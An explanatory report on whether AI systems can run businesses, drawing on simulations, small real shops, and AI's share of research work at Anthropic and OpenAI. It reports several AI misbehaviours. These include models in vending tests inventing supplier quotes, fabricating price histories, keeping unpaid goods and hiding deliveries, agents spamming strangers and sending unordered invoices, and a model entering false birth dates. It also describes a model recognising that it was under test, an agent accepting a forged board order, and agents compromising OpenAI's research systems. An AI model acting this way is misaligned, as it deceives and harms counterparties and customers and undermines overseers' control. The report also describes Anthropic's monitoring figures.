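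AI can make human mistakes too. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) asked language models how much stock to order when future demand was unknown. The models repeated the ordering errors that people make, and adjusted their orders to follow recent demand even more than people do.

All these tests are short compared with a chief executive's term. *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which an agent runs a simulated company, adds late and unreliable feedback and changing conditions. In another such test, *CEO Arena* (2026), most AI chief executives had negative average returns over 500 simulated days.

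### People, negotiation and persuasion

MGMA reports that the chief executives in the Harvard study most regretted not setting high enough standards when choosing the executives who reported to them. It is hard to test whether an AI would choose better, because the effects of a choice may take years to appear. Bandiera and colleagues found that a new chief executive takes three years to affect a firm's productivity, and a new head of research may take about as long. In a study by Dai and colleagues, a model playing the chief executive could ignore its four executives but not replace them.

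Managing senior people also means disagreeing with them. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested whether models change their answers to fit in with a group. They distinguished conforming to be right, when the others may know better, from conforming to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Up to five of the six models showed signs of both. A united group of executives could easily steer a chief executive with this tendency to avoid conflict or seek acceptance.

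Dai and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models tested in games and negotiations cooperated too much, had inconsistent attitudes to risk, and were poor at predicting what an opponent would do. Those studies used older models, and a bargaining game leaves out most of what matters in a large deal. The two sides in a real negotiation often know each other, expect to deal with each other again, and want things they will not put in writing. Altman relied on human experts to understand OpenAI's partners in the Gulf.

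People may rate an AI as more persuasive than a human, but such ratings are poor evidence that it can get people to act. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. The AI gave more facts and explained its recommendations more often. Donations were no different across the three groups, so neither the AI nor the human advisers changed people's behaviour.

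A chief executive's attention also signals priorities in a way that better arguments cannot replace. Nohria told IESE Insight that people read it this way because an hour the chief executive spends with one person is an hour not spent with someone else. An AI that can talk to every employee at once doesn't have to choose between them. Employees might like the extra access, but they could not infer from a meeting with the AI that their project had become a priority. Altman's experiment with his inbox suggests the same.

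### Answering for results

A company needs to know that an AI does a task well before handing it over, but it doesn't need to believe that the AI reasons like a person. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay introducing a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, gives four conditions that make handing over a task easier: the company can score decisions often, it can limit or reverse mistakes, it can state clearly what a good result is, and someone is accountable.

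Setting prices meets these conditions fairly well because results arrive quickly, a bad price is easy to change, and a budget can cap the losses. Buying another company meets almost none of the conditions. The essay's ladder of delegation therefore has four steps: an AI gathers information, then recommends, then makes recurring decisions within limits, and finally acts as chief executive. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that AI will enter strategy first where people can measure its performance, even if it is capable of harder reasoning.

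The fourth condition is closest to Altman's remark in July that people want to know who is responsible. A chief executive can lose their job, pay and reputation over a bad decision, and has to explain it to the board in person. An AI can also explain a decision, probably more clearly, and the board can replace it with another model. But nobody knows whether investors or employees would see that as someone answering for the result, which is a separate question from whether the law would accept it.

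### One decision, step by step

Suppose an AI company has a video app that earns $300 million a year and uses 10,000 computer chips. The head of research wants those chips for a new product, which she or he expects to earn $450 million a year. Closing the app would have a one-time cost of $100 million in refunds and cancelled contracts. The chief executive has to decide whether to close it.

An AI agent could already do the first steps by collecting the app's sales and running costs, reading the contracts, checking the $100 million and working out what each option is worth. If the forecast is right, the company would gain $50 million in the first year by switching. If the new product earned less than $400 million, about 11% below the forecast, the company would lose money on the change that year. Over two years, the product would need to earn only $350 million a year to break even. The agent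 can calculate both figures, but someone has to tell it how long the company is willing to wait to break even.

The agent could compare the $450 million forecast with past launches, and the Kickstarter contest suggests that it might judge the forecast better than most managers. But the head of research wants the chips and may have set the estimate too high. Someone who has worked with that person for years may know how much to lower it. The chief executive may also know that the app's best engineers would quit if it closed, or that an important partner has privately asked for it to stay open.

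Some of this knowledge is private only because nobody wrote it down. If the company recorded more of its meetings and past forecasts, an agent could learn that the head of research is usually 20% too optimistic. Other things would stay private because people tell them to a particular person in confidence.

The company then has to decide how big a change to make. Dai and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a company had spent several rounds building up a unit whose market then shrank by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the money and scored 35 out of 100. Qwen-Plus, which did only slightly better than Claude across all the scenarios, moved 22% and scored 88. In the earlier case of the company short of cash, Claude moved too much and Qwen too little, so a board would have trouble trusting either model with the video app on the basis of one good answer.

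The last steps need persuasion and authority. Someone must convince the engineers to stay and move to the new product, calm the partner, and order the change. An agent could draft every message, and with permission it could reassign the chips itself. The board could let it move, say, 5% of the chips each month and report the results, since the company can reverse that quickly but cannot easily bring back an app after the customers and engineers have left. So the AI might move the chips within limits while a person decides whether to close the app. That decision would matter less, though, if the AI had already moved most of the chips.

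### Does AI lack judgment?

In July 2026, Altman said that people are very good at a kind of judgment that AIs struggle with. He did not define it, which makes his claim hard to test. The Next Web took it to be the judgment of a good manager or artist.

If he meant judging which venture will succeed, the Kickstarter contest contradicts him, because the managers were not very good at it and the best AI was. *Can AI Do Strategy?* also describes work by Kumar and colleagues in which machine-learning models trained on past data could outperform human decision makers at predicting how the stock market would react to acquisitions.

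He has a better case if he meant knowing when to take a risk with the company's money. The frontier models of late 2025 stayed with the old battery technology, and the models that Dai and colleagues tested were often too cautious. But o3-mini had already beaten the average student at the battery game, and nobody has shown that experienced chief executives would do much better than the students. Companies are also slow to move money. Dai and colleagues cite research by the consulting firm McKinsey on 1,600 firms, in which those that moved more than half of their capital spending between units over a decade created much more value than those that moved less.

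A third possibility is that he meant seeing which problem the company should solve. Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar, argues that AI cannot do this, because it recombines patterns from the past while strategy has to imagine something that does not yet exist. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises the debate in which he makes this argument, and adds its own example of such thinking, Steve Jobs's decision to design the Macintosh. But the essay allows that AI might get the same results in some other way, as it did in speech recognition. The tests above cannot settle this disagreement, because all of them give the model a problem that a person has already chosen, and most also fix what counts as a good answer.

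People are not reliably good at this either. Many bold ideas fail, and it is easy to credit the ones that succeed, like the Macintosh, to good judgment afterwards. Altman's claim is most plausible for knowledge that comes from working with particular people for years, such as whose forecast to doubt and who is about to quit. A fair test would require a current model and an experienced chief executive to run similar companies for several years, with the same access to people and the same vague instructions from the board.

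## How have AI systems done when put in charge of a business?

Nobody has yet run such a long comparison between an AI and a human chief executive. The closest evidence comes from simulations and small real businesses, most of them from 2025 and 2026. In the simulations, the best models make money but earn far less than a good strategy could. In the real trials, an office shop became profitable after a bad start, but nearly all the other businesses with published results lost money. People also did more of the work than you would think from the headlines.

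### A simulated car company

Between February and July 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge had 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o each play chief executive of a car company in a computer game. They described the experiment in the Harvard Business Review article "AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs", which Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) summarises. The game imitated the American car market and used real data on prices, sales and shocks such as the pandemic. The human players were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, according to heise online's *AI as boss*.

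Players had to make their company as valuable as possible and go as long as possible without being fired by a virtual board. GPT-4o beat the human players on profitability and market share, but the board fired it sooner. Entrepreneur quotes Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, explaining that the model was "not very good at handling abrupt changes".

The result is mostly of historical interest now. GPT-4o is several generations old, and students and bankers are not the people a car company would otherwise hire. Mudassir also founded the company that designed the game. But the experiment did distinguish how well a chief executive does in normal times from whether they get through a crisis, which a profit figure alone does not.

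### A vending machine for a year

Later tests measure whether a model can run something sensibly for a long time. The best known comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies AI agents by giving them businesses to run. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as placing an order or setting a price, was easy on its own, but the models' performance often got worse as the simulation went on.

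The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and a vending machine on a San Francisco street. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them, negotiates a price and pays. The goods arrive at a storeroom, and the agent moves them to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. The simulation calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

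Andon Labs added problems it had seen with real machines. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries come late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A run lasts one simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the money in the bank at the end.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came next with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, or four times the best model's score. The record had been rising by about $822 a month. At that pace, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though AI progress has often accelerated.

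The top models kept working at a steady rate all year and found good prices by haggling or looking for better suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, did neither especially well and came only 12th in November. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how the model recognised the test and remembered the paper about it. When a supplier closed, Fable suspected a trap, and it thought customers' complaints were exam questions. It also ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices.

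A model that thinks it is being tested may behave differently when running a real shop, so Fable's low rank is weak evidence about its business sense. A model could also score higher than it deserves by using what it remembers about how the simulation sets demand.

Several models cheated. In a version of the vending test where agents run competing machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes to bargain with suppliers and broke 11 price truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It recognised that price-fixing could break American antitrust law but later moved towards a similar arrangement. Over six runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and won, so being stingy with customers was not necessary to win.

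The newer models were no more honest with suppliers. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. This is partly because the instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance counts. But real boards also set financial targets, and a company whose chief executive reads them this literally will eventually be taken to court.

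### Simulated companies with more to decide

Running a vending machine calls for few kinds of decision. *CEO-Bench*, from a team at Princeton, is much closer to a chief executive's job. The agent runs a made-up software company, NovaMind, for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, adds computing capacity and negotiates with business customers. The market has 26 groups of customers, and the agent must use sales, cancellations and complaints to work out what each group wants and would pay, while competitors keep raising what customers expect.

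The researchers ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more cash than they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs.

A simple program that used no language model beat all the models, with $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted capacity to recent use. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers reported the best of many versions they tried, while each model had three attempts at an unfamiliar market. Neither the program nor any model came close to the $2.2 billion that the researchers loosely estimate the market could yield.

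The best runs also look worse on inspection. Opus 4.8 gained many customers early but had none left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Both still scored well because they finished with a lot of cash, and the score counts only the cash held on the last day. Fable 5 was the only one of the three that still had a working company at the end. It was also still revising its plan late in the run, when Opus 4.8 had become passive.

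Other tests from 2026 gave similarly mixed results:

- *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated company's finances for 132 months. Only 16% of the runs survived to the end, and larger models did not reliably do better.
- *YC-Bench* (2026) has an agent run a start-up for a year while it can see only its last 20 turns. It must keep notes, and agents that fail to write down which clients cheated them make the same costly mistake again.
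- Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, had six AI-run farms, roasters and shops trade with one another for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. The researchers also tested whether agents with performance targets inflate their numbers, as human managers sometimes do.

*Business Arena* (Pan et al., 2026) describes a trade-off that all these tests face. Real markets are hard to score because they hide information and have no single right answer, while simple markets are easy to score but lack much of what makes business difficult. The Princeton team criticizes Vending-Bench more sharply, because its suppliers are played by a language model that may reward promises no real supplier would believe.

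### Project Vend and its AI chief executive

In 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent run a real business in Project Vend, a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Its instructions, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, called it the owner and told it to make a profit. It had web search and a tool for notes, because the shop's full history would have been too long for the model to process at once. According to Anthropic, Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

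The shop lost money. Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, and it went through what The Decoder calls an identity crisis. The model was intelligent enough to handle all of this, but it was too eager to please its customers.

In the second phase, which Anthropic wrote up in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business opened new locations in New York and London, and Claudius received better tools, including payment links that let it collect money before it ordered anything. Anthropic says it created a chief executive for the shop, an agent named Seymour Cash, to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. Seymour set goals for the business and approved its plans.

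This time the shop was mostly profitable, and discounts fell by about 80% while giveaways halved, The Decoder reports. Seymour, the chief executive, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which offset some of the savings from fewer discounts. Anthropic thought the business might have become profitable in spite of Seymour. The company changed the models and tools as well as the management, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

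The supervision may have been weak because Seymour and Claudius were both versions of Claude, and a second agent with the same habits is likely to approve the same bad requests. The two also sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" when idle.

A similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did much worse. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that reporters manipulated it into giving away everything it had. They produced an official-looking document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Seymour objected at first, then accepted it. A human chief executive would have called a director to check. This failure is the most relevant of any in these trials to a chief executive's job, because an AI that answers to a board must be able to tell whether an instruction really came from the board.

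These businesses were tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported seven vending machines, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales.

### A shop with human staff

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs soon moved on to a larger business, a café in Stockholm. The company gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported success, but after two weeks, when any new café is a novelty.

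Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, has a longer record. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and works by email and phone. The shop opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games.

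In August, an employee was dismissed on Luna's recommendation, and the story spread as the first time an AI boss had fired someone there. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a slower process with more human involvement. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and for months it gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

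Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna was more lenient than the ruthless machine people tend to imagine, but an employer that forgets its own rules can also be unfair, for example to colleagues who arrive on time. The staff were never at Luna's mercy, because Andon Labs employs them itself and guarantees their pay.

By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and the shop's revenue was far below what it cost to run the AI. Some of the $40,000 spent presumably went on opening the shop, so it may have lost money more slowly after that. A reporter from the news site SFGate, whom Slashdot quotes, found no other customers on a sunny afternoon and had to buy a soft drink from Luna by telephone, even though a clerk was at the counter.

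That clerk, Felix, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while the human staff do the physical work. Felix sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, for instance when following them would leave the shop floor empty. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still considers Luna a "decent manager" and likes how flexible it is about time off.

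Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. This is partly plausible, because Andon Labs now offers other people Pion, the platform behind its businesses, and publicity can make up for a shop's losses. But a company that only wanted publicity probably wouldn't have displayed the shop's sales on monitors for every visitor to see.

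### Starting from nothing

Luna had a lease and a good location. Two other trials in 2026 asked agents to invent a business of their own.

In the summer, the start-up Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They had bank accounts, email and a way to take payments. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents spent about $360 of their money, and running the models cost another $2,800. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 real visitors. Most put themselves to sleep for much of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

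Some of what they did was harmful. Grok collected addresses from a forum for job seekers and sent them so many offers to rewrite their CVs that one recipient started a public thread to complain. Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's code. When its email provider limited its emails, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Its recorded reasoning includes the question of whether this was too aggressive and the conclusion that it was "a legitimate sales action". People at Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs when they noticed, and cancelled the invoices.

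Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gave newer models more money and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money.

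| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did almost nothing. It spent only $65 on advertising for each business, refused to accept websites' terms of service for any of them, and asked for human help 21 times. Fable made sales but spent too much on attracting customers. Its best seller, a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, took in $338 but lost $503, the largest loss of the 15 businesses.

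Fable was closer to breaking even than the ranking suggests. It turned 1.7% of its ad clicks into sales, and Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, with the same spending, its revenue would have been about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710. The cost figure excludes computing costs, which Andon Labs did not publish, and any extra cost of serving the additional customers. Most new businesses run by people also lose money in their first 77 hours, so the trial is better evidence of how the models behave than of whether their businesses could have worked.

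Neon was the most independent of the three models and finished tasks that the others passed to a person. But it twice entered made-up birth dates on forms, and it promised customers things it did not have. Fable refused to enter a false date. A board would want Neon's independence and Fable's honesty, but none of the three models had both.

### Companies with two or three people

Cowen forecast that there would be billion-dollar companies with two or three people by about the spring of 2028. One may already exist, depending on what counts as a billion-dollar company.

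The clearest candidate is Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that its founder, Matthew Gallagher, had started it with $20,000 and AI tools, and that his brother was his only employee. Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026. That would be enough if Cowen meant yearly sales, but not necessarily if he meant what investors would pay for the company.

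AI wrote Medvi's software, produced its advertisements and answered its customers. But Gallagher chose the market and the product, and decided what to hand over to AI. Outside companies provided the doctors and pharmacies, so getting the drugs to customers took many more than two people. Medvi therefore supports Cowen's forecast about small teams, but it is not an example of an AI chief executive.

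Gallagher and his brother sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of drugs with AI tools, while the 15 businesses that AI ran by itself in December took in $826 in total. The comparison is uneven, because Medvi had far longer and is one success among a great many start-ups that got little coverage. But the difference fits the other evidence, in which AI has been much better at doing a company's work than at choosing what the work should be.

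### Titles without power

Some companies have instead given an AI an executive title. In August 2022, the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft named Tang Yu, a "virtual humanoid robot", as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company said that Tang Yu would speed up work, provide data and analysis for daily decisions, and help manage risk. Most of these are functions of office software. NetDragon's human executives kept running the group, and in its announcement the company did not name any major decision that Tang Yu could make against their wishes.

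Mika, a robot with a human face, became the "experimental" chief executive of the rum maker Dictador in the same year. It helped find possible clients and choose artists to design bottles. Mika gave interviews while Dictador's human executives still made the major decisions, which is almost the reverse of Altman's idea of staying on as the public face of an AI.

Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, made an AI system called SKAI a voting member of its board in October 2025, as *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* notes. SKAI's vote can decide a matter when the other directors are evenly split, but it cannot carry a decision that most of the board opposes. As a director, SKAI helps oversee the fund but does not run it. It is a separate question whether the law treats its vote like a person's.

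Luna has more power than any of them, although its title is only store manager. It chose the products, prices and staff, and spent real money on those choices. A company could claim to have the first AI chief executive just by giving an AI the title, so a better test would be which decisions the AI can make without a person's approval, how much it can spend, and how often people overrule it.

### From a shop to a company like OpenAI

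Poor results with a shop do not prove that an AI would run OpenAI badly. Luna has struggled to tell a coaster from an electrical cover and to sell candles on a street where nobody wants them. The head of a large company has specialists for nearly everything and spends the day on other questions, and plenty of good chief executives would probably run a corner shop badly.

Good results would not prove that an AI could run OpenAI either. Most of the tests cover one small business. *AutoVend* (2026) lists benchmarks with one online store, one supermarket or one vending machine, and itself examines how performance changes as an operation grows. None of the trials had ambitious deputies, regulators or a rival trying to hire away the best staff. They were also short, and no AI has run a real business for close to the three years that a new chief executive may need to make a difference.

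The small budgets also limited the harm the AIs could do. Luna could lose at most $100,000, and Andon Labs could step in at any time. At OpenAI, a single contract for computing power can commit the company to billions of dollars over many years, and the damage may be done before the board understands the decision. Doing well with a small budget doesn't show that an AI would be as careful with a large one, or that people could correct it in time.

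Some of these failures would matter more in a large company. Forgetting a policy, a nuisance in a shop with a few clerks, could cause a scandal in a company with thousands of employees. Inventing quotes to get a lower price from a supplier might save a vending machine business a few dollars, but it could get a large company sued. Accepting forged documents is probably the most serious failure, because the reward for fooling the chief executive grows with the company. Wall Street Journal reporters used forged documents to get free snacks, and people with far more to gain would try the same at OpenAI.

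## How much of an AI company do AI systems already run?

Altman's only dated prediction was that AIs would run 85 percent of a division of OpenAI within a few years. By late 2026, AI was writing nearly all the code at Anthropic and doing much of the daily work in OpenAI's research organisation, while people still chose most of the goals. The prediction has therefore almost come true if the 85 percent refers to doing the work, but is still far off if it includes choosing the goals.

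### Three ways to count

Suppose a division completes 1,000 tasks a month, and AI agents do 900 of them. The work also requires 200 decisions, such as which fault to fix first or whether to delay a release. The agents make 100 of these, and a manager checks 80 of those 100 before they take effect. AI then does 90% of the tasks and makes 50% of the decisions, but it makes only 10% of the decisions without human review.

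A company could truthfully publish any of these figures. Even the 10% could mislead, because a simple count gives choosing a file name the same weight as cancelling a product. Companies publish the least about important decisions, which are the ones that matter most for an AI chief executive.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its planned share listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so these figures deserve more trust than a claim in a blog post.

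The share of code that AI writes is still a poor measure of how much more engineers achieve. One guess, in an October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other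 companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A 45-fold increase in code has therefore come with roughly a doubling in the pace of progress. The two comparisons start from different periods, but that is far too little to explain the gap. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at about double the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI. The company wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

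Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. To get this figure, it sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how employees did each kind of task and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method.

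The scale comes from the research institute Epoch AI and resembles the one for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where people use no AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. It did no work at AL5. But in over 90% of the work it at least collaborated, which Huamani (2026) describes in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* as doing "large chunks of work under close human direction".

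The main weakness of the estimate is that Claude rated its own contribution. A model may overrate its own work or miss what people do. Written records also probably make AI's share look larger than it is, because agents leave a full record of their work, while a researcher may drop a bad idea without writing anything down. The rise since February is more trustworthy than the 26% figure, provided the same grader rated both months, because any generosity would have raised the February figure too. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

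Anthropic also published rare evidence about decisions no person reviews. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work in August, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer, IT之家 reports.

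Engineers also look at what their own agents produce, so people see far more than those 50 transcripts, but nobody can read a billion decisions. If every small step counts as a decision, such as opening a file or running a test, AI must already make well over 85% of the decisions at Anthropic, nearly all of them without a person's review. In the made-up division above, by contrast, each decision was big enough for a manager to care about.

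The best data on bigger decisions come from Anthropic's customers. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them as planning (such as what to do and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change). On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions.

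If a whole division worked like this, AI would make between 30% and 80% of its decisions, depending on how many were about planning, so it could not reach 85% whatever the mix of decisions. However, the customers were not running a research division, and the models have improved since April.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, the month he spoke to Cowen, Altman set two goals for OpenAI's research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. He wanted an AI as good as a research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second.

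OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) requires only that an automated research intern do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take an experienced researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured its own performance and published the result.

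OpenAI probably met the goal as it defined it, because the definition requires little independence. Its agents succeeded at more of the researchers' tasks in July than in January. But someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intern may need that much help, but a system that needed it every few hours would be a poor substitute for a researcher whose projects last months.

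OpenAI also measured how long its agents work, and found that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. That is about 76% of the combined working time. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people did. Their share would reach 85% at about 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday, and OpenAI may have passed that point by now if the summer's growth continued.

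It would be very generous to count this as fulfilling Altman's prediction. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all night on a useless experiment also adds to the total.

The company also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Agents wrote much more code in August than in January and did much more technical troubleshooting and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. "People still set our research priorities," OpenAI wrote, and people also decide which results to pursue and whether to expand, pause or release a system. In July, for example, after agents had compromised the company's research systems, people shut down the training service and paused part of the training of OpenAI's latest models for two weeks.

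AI has taken over a few small parts of running the organisation. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as people took their problems to AI agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

The published figures differ widely, even though most of them describe similar work in the same year:

| What the figure counts | AI's share |
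|---|---|
| Code contributions at Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% |
| Anthropic's research and development where Claude at least collaborates, August 2026 | Over 90% |
| Execution decisions in customers' Claude Code sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 | About 80% |
| Combined working time of people and agents in OpenAI's research organisation, August 2026 | About 76% |
| Planning decisions in customers' Claude Code sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 | About 30% |
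| Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads under supervision, August 2026 | 26% |
| Anthropic's research and development that Claude does with no human involvement, August 2026 | None |

Altman could cite the top two rows as evidence that he was right early. Most people who heard him say that AIs would run a division would probably expect something closer to the bottom two rows. None of the figures covers a finance, legal or sales department. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of agents faster than its other teams, so research is the division most likely to reach 85% first.

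### Why research may come before management

AI developers can check many research results. A researcher who changes how a model learns can train a small version and see within hours or days whether it scores better. If it doesn't, the company has lost some computing time and can try again. The computers also record every experiment, including the failures, so the next model can learn from many examples.

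A chief executive gets much less feedback on a decision such as buying another company. The results take years to show, and no company makes enough of these purchases for an AI to learn from.

Research also involves choices that are hard to check, especially what to work on. These choices are the part of research most like management, and AI is improving at the smaller ones. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But choosing the next step is much easier than choosing the project, because somebody has already decided what the project is for.

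OpenAI could have a research division that runs largely on AI while people still do nearly all of Altman's job. Success in research would be encouraging for his idea of an AI chief executive, but research is the kind of work that suits AI best. METR's finding about Anthropic's pace has the same limit, since much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

### What could slow it down

As AI takes over more of the work, the tasks still left to people take up a larger share of their time and slow down overall progress. OpenAI expects this to happen in its own research, with computing power as another limit.

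A discussion of an estimate by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, includes arithmetic on how much a project speeds up when coding gets faster. Suppose coding takes half the time on a 100-day project and nothing can replace the other half of the work. If coding becomes 45 times faster, the project takes about 51 days. Even infinitely fast coding could only double the speed. Anthropic's engineers produce far more than twice as much code as before, so people are not a strict limit on the amount of code, but they may still limit how many useful improvements come out of it.

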